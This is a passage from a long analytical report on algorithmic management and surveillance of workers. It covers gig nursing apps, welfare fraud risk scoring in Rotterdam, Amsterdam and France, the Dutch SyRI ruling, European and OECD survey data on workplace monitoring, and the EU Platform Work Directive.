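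Nineteen of the 29 workers planned to continue because they liked the job overall. Many had children or other relatives to look after and valued choosing their own shifts. This suggests that hospitals' rigid schedules helped the apps recruit workers, though it does not make the scoring fair.

The companies give the same reason for their model. In December 2023 a Clipboard Health spokesperson told Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that the platform helped people find work that fitted around their families. The company said it encouraged workers to report safety incidents and let them mark facilities they did not want to return to. These measures address the complaint about bad workplaces better than the complaint about attendance points. ShiftKey did not answer Context's questions. *The tech industry is applying an Uber-style ‘gigification’ model to nursing* (Bove,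 2026) says neither company immediately replied when Fortune asked about the 2026 report.

### How Uber's legal strategy reached nursing

Temporary nursing is much older than the apps. Until the 1950s, most nurses in American hospitals found work through registries run by nurses, and staffing agencies later filled gaps with contracts of several weeks. The AI Now Institute finds that agencies usually arrange interviews and collect less detailed performance data than the apps do. The apps' new elements were therefore single-day shifts, continuous scoring and, at many of the companies, self-employed status.

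The evidence that app control spread from gig work is better in nursing than in warehouses or offices. Uber had persuaded many states to treat it as a "transportation network company" instead of a taxi firm. Nursing platforms now ask for their own legal category, often called a "health care worker platform", with exemptions from the rules for staffing agencies or employers. Several, including CareRev and Nursa, belong to a lobbying coalition with Uber and Amazon. A co-founder of the delivery app DoorDash invested in Clipboard Health. These links identify people and organisations that could bring Uber's model into nursing, though they don't prove that a particular scoring rule came from Uber.

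Since 2022, legislators in at least 17 states have introduced bills that recognise the new category. Eight states had already passed broader laws that exempt, or may exempt, platforms from some worker protections. Three states are in both groups, so the total is at least 22. Most of the nursing bills had failed or were still pending by April 2026, but Colorado exempted the platforms from all its staffing agency rules in 2022, and Iowa gave them lighter reporting duties in 2024.

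The platforms vet applicants, score their work and handle their pay, but supporters often play down this control. In January 2026, a Wisconsin senator called the platforms an "online bulletin board". At a later meeting on the bill, one of its sponsors agreed with a union representative that the platforms followed the same model as staffing agencies. The legislative session ended without settling the matter.

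In 2025, New York instead made the platforms follow the agency rules, which include annual registration and quarterly reports on wages. Clipboard Health, Nursa and Kare, which had all lobbied there, were not operating in the state afterwards.

The methods may also be reaching hospitals' permanent staff. Mercy, a system of 51 hospitals in the Midwest, developed a scheduling app for its own employees. One of its directors said that software sets pay rates highest where the need is greatest. It is unclear whether those rates apply to employees or only to temporary workers.

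### An audit of vendors that can vary pay

Hospitals can vary pay by individual without a platform if they can buy the software. In Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* (2025), Veena Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón assessed 500 companies that market machine-learning products for managing workers, and judged that 20 were highly likely to enable pay based on surveillance.

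| Main market | High-risk vendors |
| --- | --- |
| Customer service | 5 |
| Health care | 4 |
| Last-mile delivery | 1 |
| Manufacturing | 1 |
| Several sectors | 9 |

Some of the products shape the general structure of pay, such as bonuses and pay bands, while others can change an individual's pay in response to performance or behaviour. Sixteen of the 20 vendors connect their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most products do not let workers see how the software calculates pay. The vendors' customers include Intuit, Colgate-Palmolive and Healthcare Services Group.

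The audit covers what vendors sell, so it does not measure how many employers vary pay this way. A company on the customer list may use the software only to review calls or assign tasks. Dubal and Negrón write that they "suspect" some uses and consider others "very likely". One of the health care vendors, Aidoc, is best known for software that flags urgent findings in medical scans, so any effect on nurses' or doctors' pay is presumably indirect.

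The 20 vendors are 4% of those assessed, but this figure doesn't show the share of employers or workers affected, because one vendor may have thousands of customers and another almost none. The audit could also miss cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* explains that such pay-setting is more often a set of rules and thresholds inside ordinary scheduling and payroll software, and rarely a separate tool.

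Dubal and Negrón describe these practices as spreading from ride-hailing and delivery. The audit shows that similar tools are sold elsewhere but does not trace any product or customer back to the platforms.

### Logging visits to people's homes

US law requires digital monitoring of home care workers. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires electronic visit verification for personal care and home health visits under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. For each visit, a system must record the type of service, the client, the carer, the date, the location, and the start and end times. The requirement took effect in 2020 for personal care and in 2023 for home health care. If a state does not comply, the federal government reduces its share of the cost of these services by up to one percentage point.

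The main purpose of logging the times and places of visits is to stop carers and agencies from billing for visits that never happened. The concern is reasonable, because nobody supervises a carer in a private home and some clients cannot easily report a missed visit. But the log shows only that the carer, or the carer's phone, was there, not that the client was washed or fed.

The law does not require continuous tracking, or even GPS. A carer can comply by calling from the client's landline at the start and end of a visit. States and agencies that choose a location-tracking app go further than Congress required, much as haulage firms bought more than the compulsory logging device.

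In 2021, Virginia Eubanks and the researcher Alexandra Mateescu reported in The Guardian on carers in Arkansas who had trouble getting paid because of problems with the state's app. Disability groups have objected that the systems also record where clients are, and may discourage carers from taking them out. These accounts describe real harms, but they don't show how many people are affected or how much fraud the logs prevent. A fair judgment of the law would need both.

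Visit verification came to home care as a condition of funding, not from the platforms. It reached poorly paid carers and people who depend on public benefits, which fits Eubanks's argument about who gets monitored first. But there is little sign yet that it has spread from home care to better-protected health workers.

### Which protections held

Licensing survived, at least when workers join, because the apps check their documents. It is weaker afterwards. ShiftKey's contract, for example, makes workers responsible for telling the company if a nursing board disciplines them, although they have the most to lose by doing so.

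Inspection also remained in place, but it comes late and applies mainly to the care facility. After a resident died at a Nebraska nursing home, inspectors found that ShiftKey workers on duty had not properly followed a resuscitation checklist, and that ShiftKey gave no training in the home's policies. In Texas, an aide told inspectors that nobody at the home had taught her to stay with a resident who was using the toilet. The 19th's *What happens when nurses are hired like Ubers* (2023) reports that the home stopped using her in response.

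The apps were much better at avoiding employment protections. Self-employed nurses lack guaranteed minimum pay, overtime, sick pay and, in most cases, protection from discrimination. A pending bill in Illinois would exempt platforms from a law that protects agency nurses from dismissal without just cause. Courts have sometimes restored these rights later. Bove reports that in 2025 an appeals court upheld a $9.3 million ruling against Steadfast Medical Staffing for misclassifying about 1,100 nursing workers. In 2022, Clipboard Health agreed to a $2.2 million settlement over unpaid overtime.

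Unions may have kept the apps out of some hospitals. Only one of the 29 workers reported a shift at a unionised facility, and Wells and Spilda cite early research suggesting that gig nursing is most common where there is no union. But the platforms may instead have gone where staff shortages were worst.

Nursing's rules were written mostly to protect patients. They required the apps to check qualifications but did little to limit how the apps set pay, scored workers or removed them.

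## Government: risk scores for claimants and monitoring of public employees

Governments use software to control both benefit claimants and public employees. The techniques used to score claimants are similar to those of algorithmic management, although the term does not strictly apply because claimants are not employees. Officials record details of people's lives, turn those details into a score, and can cut the income of anyone they find breaking the rules.

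### How Rotterdam ranked its claimants

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent almost two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data, part of which the city disclosed by accident. Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED analysed the material together. The Pulitzer Center also published WIRED's article as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

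The city trained the model on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person was female, and each path through it ended in a number. The software combined the 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials then ranked everyone by score and treated the top 10% as high risk. They investigated an average of about 1,000 of these people a year.

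The score itself did not reduce anyone's benefit. Some people only had to send in bank statements, but investigators went into others' homes, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayments.

The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and whether they played sport. About 20 concerned language, and 54 came from caseworkers' judgments. The software recorded any general comment by a caseworker as 1 and an empty field as 0, so a comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as the opposite comment.

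WIRED took the details of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed them step by step into those of Sara, an invented single mother. On the list ranking claimants by risk, position 30,000 is the riskiest, and everyone above 27,000 could be investigated.

| Change | Places moved | New position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | – | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
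| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

None of these changes is evidence of fraud, and the last is a common reason for needing welfare. The effect of each change also depends on the others, because the decision trees combine characteristics. For example, having children might move a man a different number of places in the ranking than it moves a woman.

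### What the reconstruction could and could not show

To isolate the effect of one characteristic, Lighthouse scored two copies of the training data that differed only in that characteristic. For gender, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to be rated high risk, and people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely as people with good Dutch. Parents were heavily over-represented among real high scorers, but changing only whether someone had a child made little difference. Most of that gap came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

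Age affected the model's risk scores most, and young people received the highest scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880.

These tests show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often, because Rotterdam refused to release data on who had actually broken the rules. The language inputs are the hardest to defend because they partly stand in for ethnicity, and the city later concluded that they were unacceptable.

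Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. Random checks had found a breach in about 21% of cases, so if the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, 1,000 investigations guided by the model would find about 315 breaches instead of 210. The other 685 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if this reading of the 50% is right, but the gain is small for a system that uses 315 pieces of information about every claimant.

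Honest mistakes also counted as a "breach". Rotterdam said that finding unreported changes early kept people from receiving the wrong amount for too long. That is a good reason to contact claimants quickly, but a weaker reason to treat them as suspects.

The city suspended the model in 2021, well before the journalists published. That April, its audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had found in *gekleurde technologie* that responsibility for the model was badly organised and that claimants could not properly see what part it had played in their selection. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Within days of the report, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop profiling citizens until it was clear whether this could be lawful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had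 tested the model itself, found bias and could not remove it.

### The SyRI ruling

By then The Hague District Court had struck down the legal basis of SyRI ("system risk indication"), a Dutch national system for finding fraud. Its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how public bodies could pool 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. The software gave points for suspicious circumstances, with more points for rarer ones. One of the government's examples was a claimant whose bank balance had grown enormously within a year. If the total score passed a threshold, an analyst checked the case and could have the ministry issue a "risk report", which stayed on file for up to two years.

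The ministry did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them. It also kept the risk model secret, even from the court, arguing that people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem, but held that nobody outside the system could verify how it worked. As a result, the court could not tell whether SyRI linked fraud to poverty or migration. It saw a real risk of such links because SyRI could process so much data and relied on risk profiles. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, which the court said was not necessarily unlawful. The court found that the analyst's check was not a sufficient safeguard, because the method for the final selection was also secret. It therefore ruled that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European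 Convention on Human Rights.

Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, called this one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). The ruling was a turning point because it made secrecy a legal weakness, but it was narrow. The court did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves, and it left in force the provision that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud. Rotterdam's own model was a separate system, and the city kept using it into the following year.

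### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from design to cancellation.

Smart Check scored new applications instead of everyone already on welfare. It used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out age, gender and nationality. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual inputs, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with serious errors. Its planners expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from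 debt collection.

The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often. The developers then adjusted the training to give less weight to non-Western applicants who had made significant errors and more weight to Western applicants who had. After this, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

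The results did not last when the city piloted Smart Check in 2023, running nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while staff reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. It now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the reverse of the original bias. Lighthouse found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not tested for.

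The sample was fairly small. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate the pilot would have included about 48 frauds, though the model was also meant to flag serious mistakes. Some of the reversal could therefore be chance. The project team wanted another 12 months to find out, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias.

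The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, one of the organisations that reviewed and approved it. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, still lists better accuracy and more equal treatment among the model's advantages, although the model showed neither in the pilot.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city had replaced one biased process with another. His criticism of the decision is fair, but it does little to support using the model, which was no more accurate than the staff.

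### Public employees under the same systems

Software that selects claimants for checks also changes the work of the officials who deal with them. Since 2011, France's family benefits system has used statistical scores to choose whom to check. Dubois, Paris and Weill (2018), in *Des chiffres et des droits*, studied two local offices and interviewed inspectors, accountants and managers. They found that the scores moved decisions about checks from local offices to the national body and left field staff with less initiative. In the terms used for other workplaces, the software directed inspectors by choosing their cases.

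Until 2005, the French system kept checks on its staff's work separate from checks on claimants. It then put both under a department for "risk management", which in practice concentrated on the information that claimants supplied. The reorganisation therefore increased scrutiny of claimants more than of staff.

Dutch caseworkers were in a similar position. In Rotterdam they provided 54 of the model's inputs, but their manual did not mention that the model would use their notes. In Amsterdam, Smart Check would eventually have replaced the caseworker who decides which applications look suspicious. The city also evaluated its staff by comparing caseworkers' errors across groups of applicants, but it assessed the whole process and not individuals. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

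The US Department of Agriculture hired Palantir to build a return-to-office tracker, which is a more direct example of a government monitoring its own workforce. Its reported purpose is to track attendance, which is narrower than the productivity scoring that some private employers use. Any claim that the department uses the records to discipline people or judge the quality of their work would be speculation. The contract shows that a large public employer bought this kind of control from an outside vendor, as private companies do, but one contract can't show how widely the federal government monitors its staff.

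### What came first

Welfare scoring is older than ride-hailing apps such as Uber, which was founded in 2009. Dubois and colleagues trace the French version to an accountant at the benefits office in Gironde, around Bordeaux, who was looking for better ways to find fraud with limited staff. The office began experimenting in 2004, using a national database of 3,000 fraudulent files, and the method went nationwide in 2011. Dutch agencies agreed to investigate fraud jointly in 2003, and in 2005 a project in 65 municipalities compared claimants' water use with what they had said about their households.

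So the platforms cannot have been the source. The dates better fit Eubanks and Doctorow's argument that people with little power get such technology first, though not perfectly. According to Dubois and colleagues, the French took their statistical methods from private business. Banks and insurers used them to estimate the risk that customers posed, mobile phone companies to predict who would not pay, and marketers to find likely buyers. In this case a technique moved from ordinary customers to claimants.

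Employers were already counting clerks' keystrokes and calls in the 1980s, so software monitoring did not reach welfare claimants before all office workers. Welfare scoring preceded Microsoft's Productivity Score by more than a decade, but no known vendor, contract or manager connects the two. The evidence supports the claim that scoring spread from commerce to welfare offices, but it shows only a similarity between welfare scoring and later workplace monitoring.

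Auditors helped spread the practice in France. The national audit court began certifying the benefit system's accounts in 2006 and strongly encouraged the use of data mining. An office that wanted its accounts approved had a reason to adopt data mining, whether or not it had a serious fraud problem. This is the kind of outside pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described.

Elsewhere, risk scoring spread mainly through consultants and software companies. Accenture presented its work in Rotterdam as an example to other cities, which is direct evidence that it hoped to sell the approach again. In the United States, EPIC's *Public Benefits, Private Vendors* reports that Deloitte, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis offered states algorithms to screen applicants and detect fraud. Deloitte made more than $410 million from fraud detection contracts during the pandemic.

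Buying a system can leave a public body unable to explain it. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard used a welfare fraud algorithm from the company Totta Data Lab. According to a government reply to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the research institute TNO found it difficult to check whether the company met the legal requirements, and the program gave different results for the same input. Nissewaard stopped using it. Rotterdam, which had taken over its model from Accenture, could at least hand over the code.

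### Weak protection inside a strict system

A welfare office has to follow far more rules than a start-up. It must comply with human rights and data protection law, submit to audits and answer to elected politicians. But most of these rules govern decisions to grant or withdraw a benefit, and officials have much more freedom in the earlier choice of whom to investigate. Dutch law in particular gives them broad leeway to profile claimants in the name of fighting fraud.

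Human involvement later in the process can make this gap harder to close. In Amsterdam's procedure, one employee checked the model's advice, a second investigated, and a third decided on the application. The city could therefore say that the decision was not automated. But by then an applicant might already have waited longer for money or been visited by an investigator. In the SyRI case, the court recognised that a risk report could significantly affect someone's life even if it never led to a penalty, but it did not rule on whether such a report counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

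SyRI's methods also predated its specific legal basis. They grew out of the 2003 agreement, and the legal basis came only in 2014. The government then introduced the system despite major objections from the data protection authority and its own legal adviser, the Council of State (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

Consultation had little effect either. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but when it then asked the city to abandon the experiment, the city went ahead. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Claimants in Amsterdam could only object, whereas a German works council can block certain monitoring systems.

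The French system has continued despite similar criticism. One advantage over Rotterdam's is that since 2009 it has drawn on a random sample of 10,500 cases a year, so it does not learn only from people whom officials already suspected. But Cnaf, the national benefits agency, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and Dubois and colleagues found that the scores in effect concentrated checks on people in insecure circumstances. In 2026 Cnaf introduced a new algorithm that it describes as more transparent. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group, alleges in a court filing that the new version still discriminates directly, including on grounds that equality law prohibits.

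## What surveys show about how far the practices have spread

Case studies show that software controls workers in warehouses, offices and hospitals, but not how many workers it controls. Several large surveys now give a rough estimate. They record what employers use or what workers experience at one moment, so they can show how common a practice is but not where an employer got it.

### Fifteen uses of software in six countries

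The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, produced the first representative figures on employers in more than one country. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the polling firm Ipsos questioned 6,047 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States between June and August 2024. Each manager answered questions about a workplace of 20 or more people.

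The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 uses of software in three groups. Four instruct workers, for example by allocating shifts or clients. Seven monitor things such as working time, speed, location, fatigue, and the content or tone of conversations. The last four set targets, reward good work, sanction poor work and keep leaderboards. The OECD calls this last group "evaluation", although rewards and sanctions count as discipline in the terms used for the earlier cases.

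| Managers whose firm uses software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do any of the 15 things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Sanction poor work | 67% | 4% | 1% |

Overall adoption in the European countries ranges from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, not far below the United States. The gap is much wider for some specific uses. Stan reports that 83% of American firms use software to reward good performance, compared with 13% in Europe, and that half of American firms have leaderboards, compared with 7% in Europe. More American firms also track the speed of work (72% against 15%) and monitor what people say or write (55% against 6%).

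Use of software that sanctions poor work averages 14% across the six countries, but no single country is close to that figure. The United States is far above it, and the other five are well below.

American firms also use more tools than European or Japanese firms. In the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers report at least ten of the 15 uses. European firms most often have three to five, and Japanese firms most often have one.

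The American figures need some caution. The OECD counts software that only partly automates a manager's task, so a program that flags slow workers for a supervisor to warn could count as a sanctioning tool. The 67% figure therefore does not mean that software dismisses people at two-thirds of American firms. It is also odd that the shares of American managers who report tools for instruction, monitoring and evaluation are identical. Firms may buy all three in one package, but some managers may have answered yes to most of a long list.

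### What workers in the European Union report

The European Commission's research centre asked workers similar questions in a survey called AIM-WORK. Interviewers called random mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025 and reached 70,316 people of working age. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents the results.

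The most common practices are familiar forms of timekeeping. Employers digitally monitor the hours of 37% of workers and record when 36% enter or leave, for example with a swipe card. They monitor 14% with cameras at work and the internet use of 14%, though these groups may overlap. They monitor the calls or emails of 12% and the keystrokes, screens or documents of 11%. Software also allocates working time for 24% of workers.

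The researchers then looked at which practices occur together, and found two distinct combinations:

- "Physical platformisation" affects about 7% of workers, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics. Employers follow where people are, using cameras, sensors or vehicle trackers, and software directs their work.
- "Informational platformisation" affects about 9% and is most common in finance and insurance. Employers monitor what people do on their computers, and software evaluates their performance.

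Only about 2% of workers face every type of monitoring and algorithmic management that the researchers distinguished, while 39% face none, including 6% who use no digital tools at all. Another 43% or so face some of these types but not all.

Workers under the physical type or the full set reported more stress, less autonomy and less flexibility. The informational type was not significantly linked to worse conditions. Lorry driving and mining were already hard jobs before employers added sensors, so the survey cannot establish that software caused the stress. But the difference between the two types is a reason not to assume that a practice affects a bank clerk and a warehouse picker in the same way.

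Platform workers report much heavier monitoring. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a European survey of people who find professional work through online platforms. Three-quarters said their time was constantly tracked, two-thirds said the platform monitored their communications, and half said it monitored their screens. The questions differ from AIM-WORK's, but the gaps are so large that wording alone probably doesn't explain them.

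### Smaller firms and ordinary employees

In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies, a group that excludes the largest employers. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The most common use was customer service, so some of the 42% may not use software to manage workers.

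In the same poll, the figure was 36% for monitoring performance and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the firms interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents both figures as shares of the firms that already use the technology. If The Brussels Times is right, only about 15% of all the firms use it to monitor performance, and about 13% use it for logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

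Almost half the companies said they did not trust automated systems to make decisions about staff. Ninety per cent said people make these decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. This suggests that most of these firms are at the low end of Wood's scale, where software assists a manager. But Uber made a similar claim and could not show in court that its reviews were meaningful, so managers' survey answers are weak evidence of how much people actually decide.

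Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey and covers employees only. Computer programs monitored the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocated tasks to 18% and set the working hours of 10%. The practices were most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and in finance, information technology and transport.

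Cleaners, labourers and others in elementary jobs reported less algorithmic management than clerks did. This does not fit the idea that control starts with the least powerful employees, though the surveys are a poor test of it. Eurofound's analysis leaves out self-employed couriers, and AIM-WORK leaves out people who cannot speak a national language. Neither was designed to study prisoners, asylum seekers or benefit claimants, who come first in Doctorow's list.

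Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management had higher workloads and more job strain, meaning that job demands exceed the resources for meeting them. Performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor well-being. In jobs that were already strained, it was associated with further exhaustion and more conflict between work and family. This seems to contradict the AIM-WORK result for offices, possibly because Eurofound's question about performance monitoring groups clerks with machine operators, while AIM-WORK separates the physical and informational types.

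### Why the figures differ

A reader could conclude from these surveys that algorithmic management affects four-fifths of European firms or a fifth of European employees. Both can be true, because a firm may use the software to manage only some of its workers. If ten firms employ 100 people each, and seven of them use scheduling software for 30 people each, then 70% of the firms use it but only 21% of the workers are under it.

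Definitions also vary. The OECD includes tools that collect data on workers without processing it, so a firm with just an electronic time clock counts as an adopter. The OECD attributes its high figures to this broad definition. Eurofound bases its measure on three questions about computer programs.

The same survey can produce very different totals. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, uses the 2024 working conditions survey to report that 42.3% of workers are affected. Eurofound's three percentages add up to only 47%, and some workers must be counted more than once because they are under more than one function, so the EPRS figure probably rests on a looser threshold. One Eurofound chart, *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), includes workers for whom a program does the task only "to some extent".

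Managers and workers also know different things. Only about half of the AIM-WORK respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring, so some probably did not know its full extent. Managers know what the firm has bought but may report tools that hardly anyone uses.

The choice of question can also change how countries rank. In EPRS figures, Denmark has the highest share of workers affected by algorithmic management, at 70%. In AIM-WORK, 21% of Danish workers have their hours digitally monitored, well below the EU average. A Danish employer may use software to assign tasks without using it to check when people arrive.

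### Functions spread separately, at least in Europe

Despite these differences, the European results show a similar pattern, in which recording hours and allocating shifts or tasks are common, automated evaluation is less common, and the complete set of practices is rare. Even the 2% with the complete set may not work under the same conditions as Uber's drivers, because someone can be subject to every type of monitoring in AIM-WORK and still have a contract, a fixed wage and pay for time spent waiting.

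This is some evidence against the idea that employers adopted the whole platform model. The most common function, recording hours, is much older than the apps. Employers could still have taken individual, rarer functions from the platforms. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite research that traces many current forms of monitoring and algorithmic management to the platform economy, but they also mention data-driven systems in car factories in the 1980s. The word "platformisation" describes how closely a job resembles platform work, not where its methods came from.

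The United States may be an exception. Three-quarters of managers there report ten or more tools, so firms are clearly adopting the functions together. They may not apply them to the same workers, since a company can time its warehouse staff, score its call-centre staff and rank its sales staff. An American survey of workers on the scale of AIM-WORK could settle whether the same workers are subject to several functions at once.

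### Law, culture, unions and digitalisation

Stan's article attributes the transatlantic gap in sanctions to law and says the OECD does too. The OECD's policy brief is more cautious, saying that lower adoption of the more consequential tools can have a range of causes, such as regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and social dialogue.

Differences in law could explain this pattern. European firms hold back most where workers have the strongest legal grounds to object. They are less likely to collect data on health, location or conversations than on working time, and they rarely use software to punish workers. American employers can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, so they take less legal risk when they act on a software-generated score.

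But law cannot easily explain why European firms also use software so little to reward people. A worker is unlikely to challenge a bonus in court, yet the American rate of using software for rewards is more than six times the European one. Data protection law applies to both rewards and sanctions, so it may discourage both. More European workers may also have their pay set by collective agreement or seniority, which would leave less for software to decide.

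Differences within the EU are also hard to attribute to EU law. The GDPR applies in every member state, but cameras monitor 50% of workers in Romania, 47% in Bulgaria and 5% in Germany. National law and enforcement may explain part of the gap. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that German restrictions help keep monitoring low there, but they also point to differences between countries in how employers organise work.

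Managers' attitudes differ too. American managers commonly told the OECD that the tools reduce bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase. Firms that used none of the tools gave cost as the main reason everywhere. The second reason was staff resistance in Europe and Japan, but a lack of skills in the United States. These answers support a cultural explanation, although culture and law are hard to separate. For example, a German manager who has always had to consult a works council may come to think of consultation as good management.

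Staff resistance also suggests that unions matter. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade union response to the OECD survey, cites Nordic evidence that these systems harm workers less when workers have real influence over company decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and kept the productivity gains. Both sources favour collective bargaining, and their evidence is more about a system's effects than about whether firms adopt it. In the OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but TUAC says they mainly consulted managers.

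The OECD describes Japanese business as less digitalised, which helps to explain why fewer Japanese firms adopt any of these tools, since the tools depend on basic digital systems. Lower digitalisation does not explain why the Japanese firms that do use them so rarely use them to sanction poor work. Among firms that use at least one of the tools, about 74% in the United States use software for this purpose, compared with 5% in Europe and 2 or 3% in Japan.

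Monitoring also does not simply follow the spread of computers. Workers in Romania and Bulgaria use computers less than the EU average but are among the most heavily watched by camera. Danish workers use digital tools more than most, but only 7% report being watched by camera.

Law probably explains part of the gap in sanctions, because sanctions are where the legal risks differ most. Six countries at one date are far too few to show how much it explains, especially since four of them share much of their law.

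### The data that would settle more

A panel survey, which returns to the same workplaces every year or two, could better distinguish between these explanations. If a state or country changed its rules, researchers could compare workplaces there with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the change. California's new laws on AI at work would allow such a comparison. If employers there dropped software that sanctions workers while employers in neighbouring states kept it, that would be much stronger evidence for the legal explanation than the contrast between America and Europe.

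Measuring how far the practices have spread over time would require surveys that keep the same questions. In an earlier survey of Germany and Spain by the European Commission research centre that ran AIM-WORK, about a third of workers said they used no digital tools at work. In AIM-WORK, which covered the whole EU, about 8% said so. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think most of the change came from rewording the question, not from new technology.

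To test whether the practices migrated, researchers would also need to ask when a firm first used each function, which vendor supplied it, and whether the firm had copied another organisation. They would have to include contractors and labour platforms as well as conventional employers, and interview workers at the same sites to find out whom the software manages. They could then check whether a practice reached couriers or agency staff before permanent employees.

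## From rules for couriers to rules for all employers

Limits on software control have also spread between sectors, though usually years after the software did. Spain's 2021 "rider law", for example, was mainly about food couriers, whom it presumed to be employees. But the same decree also required every company with a works council, including banks and supermarkets, to tell the council how algorithms influence decisions about working conditions.

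The European Union may now do something similar on a larger scale.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A nursing app like ShiftKey would probably qualify if it operated in Europe, but an ordinary hospital would not, even if it used software to monitor its staff closely.

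The directive makes it easier for people to claim employee status. If the facts point to direction and control, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include the platform's use of automated systems, so a company gains less by managing people with offers and ratings instead of orders. The presumption does not cover tax or social security cases unless a country chooses to include them.

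Most of the rules on software protect self-employed workers too. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They may not use them to predict whether someone will join a union or strike, or to infer their health, ethnicity or migration status. They may not identify a worker by searching a database of faces, though the wording seems to allow them to compare a driver's selfie with the driver's own stored photo.

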